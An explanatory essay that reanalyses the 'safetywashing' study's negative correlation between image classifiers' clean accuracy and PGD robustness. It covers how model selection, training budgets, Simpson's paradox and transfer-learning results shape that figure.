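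adamk replied that the authors had not thought closely about the choice between slopes and correlations, and had used correlations to have one standard measure across benchmarks. He agreed that spread was the more natural way to put the point. If a benchmark correlates highly with capability but all models score about the same, a method aimed at safety can still stand out, since capability alone moves the score very little. He thought this was usually true but not always, and added that scores can bunch together for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality.

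The objection matters more for PGD than for most of the language benchmarks. Ren and colleagues report slopes for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but none for PGD. Without the slope or the individual scores, a reader can't tell from the −41.8% correlation whether an extra ten points of clean accuracy goes with a large or negligible loss of robustness.

Another commenter, shash42, argued that the method describes the history of AI development more than it describes the benchmarks. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models may have had more safety training, which would produce a positive correlation even if capability did not improve safety. An evaluator could also deliberately lower a correlation by including more models with special safety training.

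adamk accepted that a correlation depends on the chosen models and does not show a causal link. He defended it as a practical starting point for finding problems that will persist as models improve. In his view, the method works best within one class of models that have had the same kind of training, or even within one family. The NeurIPS version applies a narrower rule of this sort to vision, counting only networks with an L∞ training budget of 4/255 or 8/255 as robust, and reports a "strong correlation" between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD at 8/255, apparently a positive one.

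## Why is the correlation negative, and would other models reverse it?

The two versions of the safetywashing study probably report correlations with opposite signs because they count different models as robust. In the first version, Ren and colleagues include adversarially trained networks however small the training budget, while the NeurIPS version leaves out weakly trained ones.

### Which models are on the list?

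The appendix to the first version names 64 models, including the standard ResNet-50.

| Training | Architectures | Training budgets | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 attacks | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50-2, Wide ResNet-50-4 | Nine, from 0.01 to 5 | 36 |
| L∞ attacks | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50-2 | Five, from 0.5/255 to 8/255 | 15 |
| L2 attacks | DenseNet, ResNeXt-50, VGG-16, ShuffleNet, MnasNet, MobileNet | 3 | 6 |
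| L∞ attacks | ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt, in two sizes each | 4/255 | 6 |
| Standard | ResNet-50 | None | 1 |

Of the 64 models, 52 are versions of four closely related ResNets. Developers trained 42 of them against L2 attacks, but the test uses an L∞ attack. Only three models trained at the test's budget of 8/255: a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a Wide ResNet-50-2.

The first 58 entries match the family of networks from 2020 whose clean accuracies are public. The paper does not give each model's PGD score, so explaining the −41.8% correlation requires using tests of similar networks to infer how these models rank under attack.

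### One network at several training budgets

The best such test comes from MadryLab, Aleksander Mądry's research group, which publishes trained networks with its software library *robustness*. The group trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet at two L∞ budgets, then attacked both networks and a standard ResNet-50 at three test budgets. The table shows accuracy under 100-step PGD.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Test at 4/255 | Test at 8/255 | Test at 16/255 |
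|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.13% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 4/255 | 62.42% | 33.38% | 12.73% | 1.37% |
| 8/255 | 47.91% | 33.03% | 19.52% | 4.82% |

The attack is reasonably thorough. Its step size is 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, so a colour value can cross its whole allowed range, and using 20 steps instead of 100 changes each score by at most about 0.4 points. MadryLab did not tune the training settings and expects tuning would add a few points of robust accuracy.

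At 8/255, the three networks rank in opposite orders on clean and robust accuracy, so the rank correlation is −100%. Ren and colleagues do not report the slope for PGD, but these accuracies give a rough estimate. Clean accuracy falls by 1.1 points for each point gained under attack between standard training and training with a budget of 4/255, and by 2.1 points for each point gained between 4/255 and 8/255.

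The correlation also depends on the test budget. At 4/255, the network trained at 8/255 does slightly worse than the one trained at 4/255, and the correlation is only −50%. Training for a larger budget than the test uses lowers clean accuracy in exchange for protection against perturbations larger than any in the test.

MadryLab's results for CIFAR-10 show this with four networks and L2 attacks. As the training budget increases, clean accuracy falls from 95.3% to 92.8%, 90.8% and 81.6%. The last column gives the rank correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

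| L2 test budget | Standard | Trained at 0.25 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.3% | 81.2% | 82.3% | 75.5% | −40% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 62.1% | 70.1% | 68.6% | −80% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 20.7% | 40.2% | 52.6% | −100% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 18.1% | −100% |

The correlation ranges from −40% to −100% across the rows, even though every row uses the same networks. Ren and colleagues tested at 8/255, the largest L∞ training budget on their list. That choice favours the copies with the lowest clean accuracy, which makes the correlation within each architecture about as negative as it can be. Testing the same 63 models at 1/255 or 2/255 would probably have given a weaker negative correlation.

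### Networks with almost no adversarial training

Most of the L2 budgets on the list are tiny compared with the attack. Changing every colour value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 12.2, but 24 of the models were trained against perturbations of length 0.5 or less.

Comparing lengths overstates the mismatch somewhat, because an L2 attacker uses length more efficiently. Where the loss is roughly linear with gradient *g*, an L∞ attack with budget ε raises it by ε Σ|*g*ᵢ|, and an L2 attack with budget *r* raises it by *r*√(Σ*g*ᵢ²). If the entries of the gradient follow a normal distribution, the average of |*g*ᵢ| is about 0.8 times their typical size, and the two attacks are equally strong when

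*r* ≈ 0.8 × 12.2 ≈ 9.7.

If the gradient is concentrated in one part of the image, the equivalent L2 budget is smaller. Even so, PGD at 8/255 is probably much stronger than any L2 attack used to train these networks. For a network trained at an L2 budget of 1, it is up to ten times as strong.

Robust accuracy falls quickly once the attack exceeds the training budget. MadryLab's ResNet-50 trained at 4/255 has a robust accuracy of 33.4% at 4/255, 12.7% at 8/255 and 1.4% at 16/255. The CIFAR-10 network trained at an L2 budget of 0.25 drops from 81.2% at that budget to 0.5% at a budget of 2. Networks trained at L2 budgets of up to 1, or L∞ budgets of up to 1/255, should therefore score close to zero in a test at 8/255. The list includes 34 of these, or 35 with the standard ResNet-50, which is more than half.

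PGD can hardly rank these 35 models, because their scores are all near zero and differ by only a few images. As a group, though, they strongly affect the correlation, because they kept nearly all of their clean accuracy. The other 23 members of the 2020 family had larger training budgets. If each of the 35 is paired with each of the 23, the model from the 35 has the higher clean accuracy in 760 of the 805 pairs, or 94%. In nearly all of these pairs, therefore, the more accurate model is the less robust one.

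### Different networks at one training budget

RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard instead tests all its models with AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Developers normally train their models for that same budget, so the models differ little in training budget but a lot in architecture, size and training recipe.

The list that Croce and colleagues maintain gives clean and robust accuracy for 29 robust ImageNet models. Ranking them on both measures gives squared rank differences that add up to 360, so the Spearman correlation is

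ρ = 1 − 6 × 360 / (29 × (29² − 1)) = 0.91.

The correlation on this list is +91%, compared with −41.8% in the safetywashing study. It is still +85% among the 12 most robust models, so it does not come only from the weak older networks at the bottom of the list. The largest exception is a Swin-L from 2024, which ranks second in clean accuracy at 79.4% but only 13th in robust accuracy at 53.8%.

Model size explains part of the pattern. Six of the 29 models come from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), a study of which architectures suit L∞ adversarial training. It compares architectures with similar parameter counts so that size does not distort the result, but its models on the leaderboard come in several sizes.

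| Model | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 72.7% | 49.5% |
| ConvNeXt-S + ConvStem | 74.1% | 52.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 75.9% | 56.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem | 77.0% | 57.7% |
| ViT-S + ConvStem | 72.6% | 48.1% |
| ViT-B + ConvStem | 76.3% | 54.7% |

Both accuracies rise with every increase in size. The two designs of comparable size, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S, also have similar scores on both measures.

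The training recipe matters as well. The leaderboard has two models with the same Swin-B architecture. The one from 2022 has 74.7% clean accuracy and 38.3% accuracy under attack, while the one from 2023 has 76.2% and 56.2%, a gain of about 18 points in robust accuracy with no loss of clean accuracy.

The +91% has its own selection problem. Developers usually submit the version of a network with the best balance of accuracy and robustness, not the range of versions they could produce by changing the training budget. The leaderboard therefore shows progress from one generation of networks to the next but little of the trade-off within each network. The 29 entries are also not independent, because some are modified copies of others.

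AutoAttack at 4/255 is a different test from PGD at 8/255. Models trained for 4/255 would probably score lower at 8/255 but rank in much the same order, though the leaderboard doesn't measure this.

### Simpson's paradox

Three networks are enough to produce both positive and negative correlations. The table compares their standard versions with versions trained at 4/255. The clean accuracies of the standard versions come from the 2020 family, and the other figures come from the list by Croce and colleagues. They measured 0.00% accuracy under attack for a standard ResNet-50, and the zeros for the other two standard networks are assumed from that result.

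| Network | Standard: clean | Standard: attacked | Trained at 4/255: clean | Trained at 4/255: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 0% | 52.9% | 25.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0% | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 77.0% | 0% | 68.5% | 38.1% |

The correlation is −70% across all six networks, but +100% among the three adversarially trained ones. It is undefined among the three standard networks because they all score zero on robustness. Every standard network is more accurate on clean images than every adversarially trained one, and this difference between the groups outweighs the positive trend within the adversarially trained group.

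This reversal is a mild case of Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups removes or reverses a trend that appears within them. In the textbook version, every group shows the opposite trend to the pooled data, but here only one group shows a positive trend and the other shows none.

The same thing would happen to the leaderboard if it listed more standard models. It lists one, a ResNet-50, and including it lowers the correlation from +91% to +83%. Standard models with higher clean accuracy would each lower it more. Many of them beat all 29 robust models on clean images, since every robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison is less accurate than the median standard model. If these standard models have zero accuracy under attack, adding seven of them to the 29 lowers the correlation to about +1%, and adding eight lowers it to −7%. Adding 29, so that half the set is standard, lowers it to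 −68%.

A simple model shows what decides the sign. Let *Q* stand for the quality of a network (its architecture, size and training recipe) and *T* for its training budget, and suppose that

clean accuracy = *aQ* − *bT*
robust accuracy = *cQ* + *dT*,

where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are positive. If *Q* and *T* vary independently across a set of models, the covariance of the two accuracies is

*ac* × Var(*Q*) − *bd* × Var(*T*).

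The correlation is positive if the models differ mainly in quality and negative if they differ mainly in training budget. Both collections fit this pattern, although real accuracies are not linear in either quantity and robust accuracy can't fall below zero. The training budget *T* hardly varies on the leaderboard. On Ren and colleagues' list, L2 budgets differ by a factor of 500 and L∞ budgets by a factor of 16, while most of the networks are ResNets from one project.

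### A rough reconstruction

The public clean accuracies can be used to estimate whether the mix of models on the list could by itself produce a correlation near −41.8%. Suppose that the 35 barely trained models tie at zero under PGD, the other 23 members of the 2020 family rank above them in an order unrelated to their clean accuracy, and the six newer networks (ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt) take the top six places. The clean accuracy used for these six, 75%, is a guess based on Croce and colleagues, who list comparable Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B models at about 76% and a ConvNeXt-S at 74%.

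Under these assumptions, the rank correlation for the 64 models is −48%. The close agreement with −41.8% is partly luck, since the correlation would be −57% if the six newer networks had a clean accuracy of 72%, and −34% if they had 77%. The three networks trained at 8/255 might also beat some of the six, which would make the correlation slightly more negative.

In the reconstruction, removing the 24 models with L2 training budgets of 0.5 or less leaves 40 models and a correlation of about −4%. Those 24 are classed as adversarially trained, but they should behave almost exactly like standard models under an attack at 8/255. The negative correlation seems to depend largely on counting them as robust models.

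This would also explain the NeurIPS version's result. That version excludes networks trained against L2 attacks or at L∞ budgets of 2/255 or less. Applied to the first version's list, this rule would keep only 12 models, nine trained at 4/255 and three at 8/255. Because most of them share one budget, differences in quality have more influence on the ranking.

### How uncertain is the figure?

The 95% interval of −61% to −18% for 63 independent models comes from converting ρ to

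*z* = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)),

which has a roughly normal distribution with a standard error of √(1.06/(*n* − 3)). For ρ = −0.418 and *n* = 63, *z* is −0.445 and the standard error is 0.133. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives the two ends of the interval.

The real models are far from independent. Two copies of ResNet-50 trained at L2 budgets of 0.01 and 0.03 are practically the same network, so the second adds almost no information. The list contains only 16 distinct architectures. If it held only as much information as 16 independent models, the interval would run from −76% to +11% and would no longer exclude a correlation of zero.

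That correction is crude, because versions of one architecture with very different training budgets provide separate information. A better method would be to draw 16 architectures at random from the list, allowing repeats, include every version of each one drawn, and recompute the correlation. Repeating this thousands of times would show how much the result depends on the particular architectures. This method requires each model's PGD score.

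A confidence interval describes how much a figure would vary if someone drew new models from the same population. It does not cover the larger uncertainty about what population these models represent. They are the networks that a few research groups happened to release, and the 2020 developers chose to train four architectures at nine L2 budgets for a project on transfer learning. If those developers had chosen three large budgets instead of nine mostly small ones, the correlation could easily have been near zero or positive.

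### What caused what?

In the 2020 family, the developers raised the training budget, which increased robustness and lowered clean accuracy. This alone produces a negative correlation, even if capability has no effect on robustness, so the correlation doesn't show that making a model more capable makes it easier to fool.

adamk and colleagues advise focusing on safety problems that scale does not solve. Robustness to PGD attacks may well be such a problem, but the −41.8% correlation is weak evidence for it, since the models on the list differ mainly in how developers trained them against attacks. Standard networks provide better evidence, because their accuracy under attack at these budgets stays near zero however accurate they are on clean images.

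Testing whether capability itself affects robustness requires varying capability while keeping the robustness training fixed. For image classifiers, that means training networks of several sizes on several amounts of data, with the same recipe and an L∞ budget of 8/255, then testing them all at 8/255. The ConvNeXt and ViT series come close to this design at 4/255, and in both, the larger and more accurate networks are more robust.

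Language models show a similar pattern. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) describes experiments on models of different sizes, some adversarially trained and others fine-tuned only on clean data. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the input, chosen at random or found with GCG, the gradient-based search that Ren and colleagues also used. The added tokens seldom change the correct answer, since a spam email with a few extra tokens is still spam. Robustness improved clearly with scale among the adversarially trained models and only a little among the others. Scale seems to help mainly when models are trained for robustness, though these results are for text and can't be applied directly to photographs.

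At a fixed budget, adversarial training appears to make image classifiers' robustness rise with capability, which meets Ren and colleagues' standard for success.

Standard networks need a separate experiment, because an attack at 8/255 reduces the accuracy of all of them to about zero. Even at an L2 budget of 0.5, MadryLab's standard ResNet-50 keeps only 3.0% accuracy. An experimenter could use much smaller budgets, or measure the smallest perturbation that fools each network on each image, and compare the results across networks with different clean accuracies. A negative correlation between clean accuracy and robustness would be evidence that more capable classifiers are more fragile, because none of the networks would have had adversarial training.

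## Are adversarially trained models less capable in other ways?

Every comparison so far has measured capability by clean accuracy on ImageNet. This is reasonable for standard networks, since Simon Kornblith and others found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy also do better on other image datasets. Adversarially trained networks learn different features, so the same may not be true of them. If they lose accuracy on ImageNet but not on other tasks, the correlation of −41.8% is weaker evidence about capability than it seems.

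### Reusing the networks on other datasets

Transfer learning, which adapts a network trained on ImageNet to a new dataset, offers a direct test. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues did this for 12 datasets in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). They used the 2020 family of networks, mainly its four ResNets, each in one standard version and nine L2-trained versions.

They adapted each network in two ways. With fixed features, they froze the network and trained only a new final layer, so the result depends on what the network had learned from ImageNet. With fine-tuning, they continued to train all the weights. The table compares the best standard network with the best adversarially trained one and gives the training budget of the network that did best with fixed features.

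| Dataset | Fixed features: standard | Fixed features: robust | Budget | Fine-tuned: standard | Fine-tuned: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.7% | 44.1% | 0.05 | 86.6% | 86.2% |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.4% | 50.7% | 0.01 | 75.7% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 3 | 97.6% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.1% | 3 | 86.0% | 89.0% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.1% | 92.8% | 0.25 | 94.8% | 95.6% |
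| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.8% | 85.1% | 0.03 | 86.6% | 87.6% |
| Cars | 44.6% | 50.7% | 0.05 | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| DTD (textures) | 70.1% | 70.4% | 0.03 | 75.8% | 76.9% |
| Flowers | 91.9% | 91.8% | 0.01 | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| Food | 65.8% | 69.3% | 0.01 | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 91.8% | 92.1% | 0.03 | 94.2% | 94.5% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 55.9% | 58.8% | 0.01 | 63.7% | 64.9% |

With fixed features, the robust network scores higher on 11 of the 12 datasets, and its average gain across all 12 is 5.1 points. Fine-tuning shrinks the average gain to 0.8 points, probably because the network can then replace features that do not suit the new task. Robust networks were also slightly better starting points for object detection, raising average precision, the usual score for that task, from 52.8 to 53.9 on the PASCAL VOC dataset.

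These gains are weak evidence about networks that resist PGD at 8/255. On ten of the 12 datasets, the best fixed-feature model had a training budget of 0.25 or less, and at those budgets the winning architecture, Wide ResNet-50-4, stays within a percentage point of its standard version's accuracy on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained at a budget of 3 better shows how much capability is lost with substantial robustness. Its ImageNet accuracy is 62.8%, compared with 75.8% for the standard ResNet-50. With fixed features, it does better than the standard model on Aircraft and the two CIFAR datasets but worse on the other nine, by 8.4 points on Pets and 11.3 on Birdsnap.

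The comparison also favours the robust networks, because it compares the best of 36 of them with the best of only four standard ones. With 36 attempts, some will score well by luck. Luck could explain the gains on DTD and Pets, which are 0.3 points or less, especially as the DTD test set has only 1,880 images.

The standard version of Wide ResNet-50-4 also looks like an outlier. Adversarially training this architecture with a budget of 0.01, which amounts to less than a hundredth of a brightness step per colour value, raised its fixed-feature accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.8% to 89.9%. The same budget slightly lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet-50-2. Robustness is unlikely to explain a ten-point gain in only one architecture, so the standard network may have differed in some other way. Excluding this architecture from both the standard and robust models cuts the average fixed-feature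 gain on the ten datasets other than CIFAR from 2.6 points to 0.8.

The gains on CIFAR, however, also appear at 8/255, the L∞ budget of most interest here. With fixed features, the ResNet-50 adversarially trained at that budget scores 93.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.2% for the standard version, and 76.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 55.6%. According to Salman and colleagues, a separate study, *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020), reached similar conclusions about transfer.

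### Why worse ImageNet features can be better elsewhere

Salman and colleagues propose that ImageNet accuracy and robustness each improve transfer when the other is held fixed. They tested the claim about accuracy on six other architectures, all adversarially trained with a budget of 3. Among these networks, ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variance in CIFAR-10 accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 79% among standard versions of the same architectures.

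ImageNet accuracy does not reliably predict performance on other tasks when the adversarial training budget varies. Across the ten versions of ResNet-50, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and fixed-feature accuracy, calculated from the published scores, is −99% for CIFAR-10 and +84% for Pets. Networks that are less accurate on ImageNet therefore tend to do better on CIFAR-10 and worse on Pets.

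Much of the difference probably comes from how much detail each task requires. Robust networks learn to ignore faint detail, which may be needed to separate two bird species or dog breeds but not to tell a ship from a horse. CIFAR images also have to be enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels across before an ImageNet network can process them. Each original pixel then covers 49 pixels, so any difference between two images becomes seven times as large in the L2 norm, and the fixed-size perturbations used in training can cancel a smaller share of it.

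Salman and colleagues tested this by shrinking the images in every dataset to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging them again, which removes fine detail. The table shows fixed-feature accuracy for the standard ResNet-50 and the version adversarially trained with a budget of 3.

| Dataset | Original images: standard | Original images: robust | Shrunken images: standard | Shrunken images: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
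| Birdsnap | 48.4% | 37.1% | 13.9% | 23.0% |
| Caltech-101 | 89.0% | 87.4% | 56.6% | 78.9% |
| DTD | 68.1% | 59.6% | 41.3% | 43.8% |
| Food | 65.5% | 58.9% | 36.5% | 46.5% |
| Pets | 90.9% | 82.5% | 54.0% | 69.4% |
| SUN397 | 54.7% | 49.3% | 23.6% | 33.9% |

The robust network does worse than the standard one on all six datasets at the original resolution, but it does better on all 12 shrunken datasets, which include those six. This strongly supports the idea, although Salman and colleagues do not treat it as conclusive. It could also mean that standard features break down on enlarged, blurry images. In either case, the robust network depends less on fine detail.

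Other researchers had found that robust features are closer to human ones in some respects. For example, one can approximately reconstruct an image from a robust network's features. This similarity might also help transfer, but *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning*, Microsoft's plain-language account of the experiments, calls the cause an open question.

### Fog, noise and unfamiliar backgrounds

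Adversarial training helps a network tolerate worst-case small perturbations, but it can make the network less accurate on images with ordinary damage. The usual test is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reports that adversarial training lowered average accuracy on this test from 39.2% to 29.1% for a ResNet-50 and from 45.0% to 35.0% for a ResNet-152.

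Much of the robust model's lower accuracy on damaged images reflects its lower accuracy on clean ones. The standard ResNet-50 keeps 52% of its clean accuracy on the damaged images, and the robust one, which is 60.5% accurate on clean images, keeps 48%. The drop was worst for fog and low contrast, which weaken every pattern in the image. This probably hurts a network that has learned to ignore weak patterns.

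Training on random noise did much better, raising the ResNet-50's accuracy on the images damaged in ways other than noise from 42.3% to 47.1% while lowering clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. It gave far less protection against PGD than adversarial training did, so robustness to PGD and robustness to image damage are largely separate.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, objected that earlier studies had used public robust models without adjusting the perturbation budget used in training. The objection is fair. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, L∞ training at 1/255 raised accuracy from about 74.5% to 82.7%, while training at the usual 8/255 lowered it to 73.8%. The gains were much smaller on a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, where the best L2 budget raised accuracy from 47.5% to 48.4% and the best L∞ budget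 raised it to 47.7%.

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tested twenty adversarially trained models and found that they relied more on backgrounds than standard models did. This made them less accurate on images where objects appeared against unusual backgrounds.

Their explanation starts from a linear model with weights θ that predicts a number from normally distributed features. Its average loss under attack is

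*c*₂σ² + (*c*₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²,

where σ² is the ordinary squared error, *c*₁ is about 0.8 and *c*₂ is 1 − *c*₁². The last term measures what the attacker gains. For an L2 attack, ‖θ‖_q is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and for an L∞ attack it is the sum of their absolute values.

Suppose a model puts a weight of 1 on the object and none on the background. The weight norms relevant to L2 and L∞ attacks are then both 1. If the model instead puts 0.5 on each, the norm for L2 attacks falls to 0.71, but the norm for L∞ attacks stays at 1. Relying partly on the background therefore protects against L2 attacks, because the attacker has to spread the budget over more features. It helps against L∞ attacks only if the background feature has larger values than the object feature, because the model can then use a smaller weight. The experiments agreed with this, and the effect was stronger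 for L2 training than for L∞ training.

### Unequal losses between classes

Average accuracy can hide large losses in particular classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (*To be Robust or to be Fair*, 2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD at 8/255 and compared the error rates of the two hardest and two easiest classes.

| Class | Clean error, standard | Clean error, robust | Error under PGD, robust |
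|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Adversarial training added 23.5 points to the error on cats and only 4.3 points to the error on cars. The hardest class also gained the least robustness. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also reports that adversarial training widens the gaps between CIFAR-10 classes.

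Errors on cats and cars both roughly tripled, so adversarial training may widen the gap between classes partly by multiplying whatever errors a network already makes. Xu and colleagues argue that this is not the full explanation. They prove that, in a problem with one compact class and one spread-out class, the best robust linear classifier places its boundary closer to the harder, spread-out class than a standard classifier does. It therefore makes more errors on that class and fewer on the compact one.

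On ImageNet, a robust network may lose even more accuracy when distinguishing similar classes, such as dog breeds, than it does on average. The poor transfer results on Pets and Birdsnap also suggest this.

### Image encoders for language models

Systems that answer questions about pictures often combine an image encoder with a language model. The encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which a small connecting network converts into a form the language model can process. One common encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. CLIP can also classify images by comparing each one with the names of the possible classes. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it requires no further training.

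An attacker can use PGD on the whole system, changing the picture to raise the loss on the correct answer. *Robust CLIP* (2024) defends against this by adversarially training only the encoder. An earlier method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to classify attacked ImageNet images correctly. The new method, FARE, uses no labels. It alters each picture to push its representation away from the one the original CLIP gives, and trains the encoder to keep the two close. The language model can then use the new encoder without being retrained. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes TeCoA as prone to overfitting and develops a method that guides training with better text.

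Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) report the most detailed scores in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They fitted different encoders to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, and attacked the system at 8/255 with a strong version of APGD that tries several correct answers as targets. COCO tests captions, which are scored by their agreement with human captions on a scale that can exceed 100. OKVQA questions need outside knowledge, and TextVQA questions are about writing in the picture. The first three robust encoders in the table were trained with a budget of 4/255. The two AdvXLCLIP encoders went through AdvXL's web-scale adversarial training but not its final stage on ImageNet.

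| Encoder | COCO: clean | COCO: attacked | OKVQA: clean | OKVQA: attacked | TextVQA: clean | TextVQA: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 121.3 | 1.6 | 56.3% | 0% | 42.9% | 0% |
| FARE | 108.7 | 17.9 | 52.4% | 8.1% | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained only on ImageNet | 77.3 | 11.3 | 45.0% | 8.2% | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| AdvXL-H | 106.3 | 43.9 | 51.2% | 23.0% | 21.0% | 8.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 53.1 | 53.8% | 26.6% | 39.0% | 16.4% |
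| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.7 | 57.2 | 54.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% | 17.8% |

The loss is again larger on tasks that depend on fine detail. FARE scores 7% lower than standard CLIP on OKVQA but 28% lower on TextVQA, which requires reading small letters. The ViT-B/16 loses far more, but this can't be attributed to adversarial training alone, because the model is smaller than CLIP and wasn't trained on captions, and the comparison includes no standard ViT-B/16.

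AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the standard CLIP encoder and scores close to it on all three clean tests, and far better under attack. Each test used only 500 images, so a gap of two or three points could be due to chance. The two encoders also learned from different data, so a standard encoder trained on AdvXLCLIP-L's data might do even better.

The two H encoders show most directly that ImageNet can be a misleading measure of capability. AdvXL-H has an extra stage of adversarial training on ImageNet, meant to make it a better ImageNet classifier. Its caption score is 16 points lower than that of the encoder without this stage, and its TextVQA accuracy is half as high.

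To test zero-shot classification, Malik and colleagues trained a linear map from each robust encoder's features to CLIP's and ran ten-step PGD attacks at 1/255. The AdvXL encoders kept strong accuracy across several datasets, while networks adversarially trained only on ImageNet transferred poorly.

Adversarial training of the rest of the system brings back the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the starting point, it raised average question-answering accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%. With standard CLIP, it lowered clean accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% and left the system with no robustness to the strong attack.

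Models without adversarial training can also differ in robustness. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran PGD on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. The Llama model answered fewer questions correctly on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack. This is weak evidence that capability itself makes such systems vulnerable to attack, because the study compared only two models and the Llama model had less accuracy to lose.

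### Which abilities fall, hold or rise?

Substantial adversarial training on ImageNet weakens abilities that depend on fine detail, such as telling breeds apart or reading text, and usually lowers accuracy in fog or low contrast. It improves recognition of broad categories in small or blurry images, at least when the features stay fixed. After light adversarial training, most abilities stay the same or improve slightly. Captioning and general question answering can also remain good after heavier training if the encoder learns from enough images and captions.

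Using ImageNet accuracy as the capability score therefore affects the correlation. Among versions of one ResNet, accuracy on Pets would correlate negatively with robustness at 8/255, as ImageNet accuracy does, but fixed-feature accuracy on CIFAR-10 would probably correlate positively.
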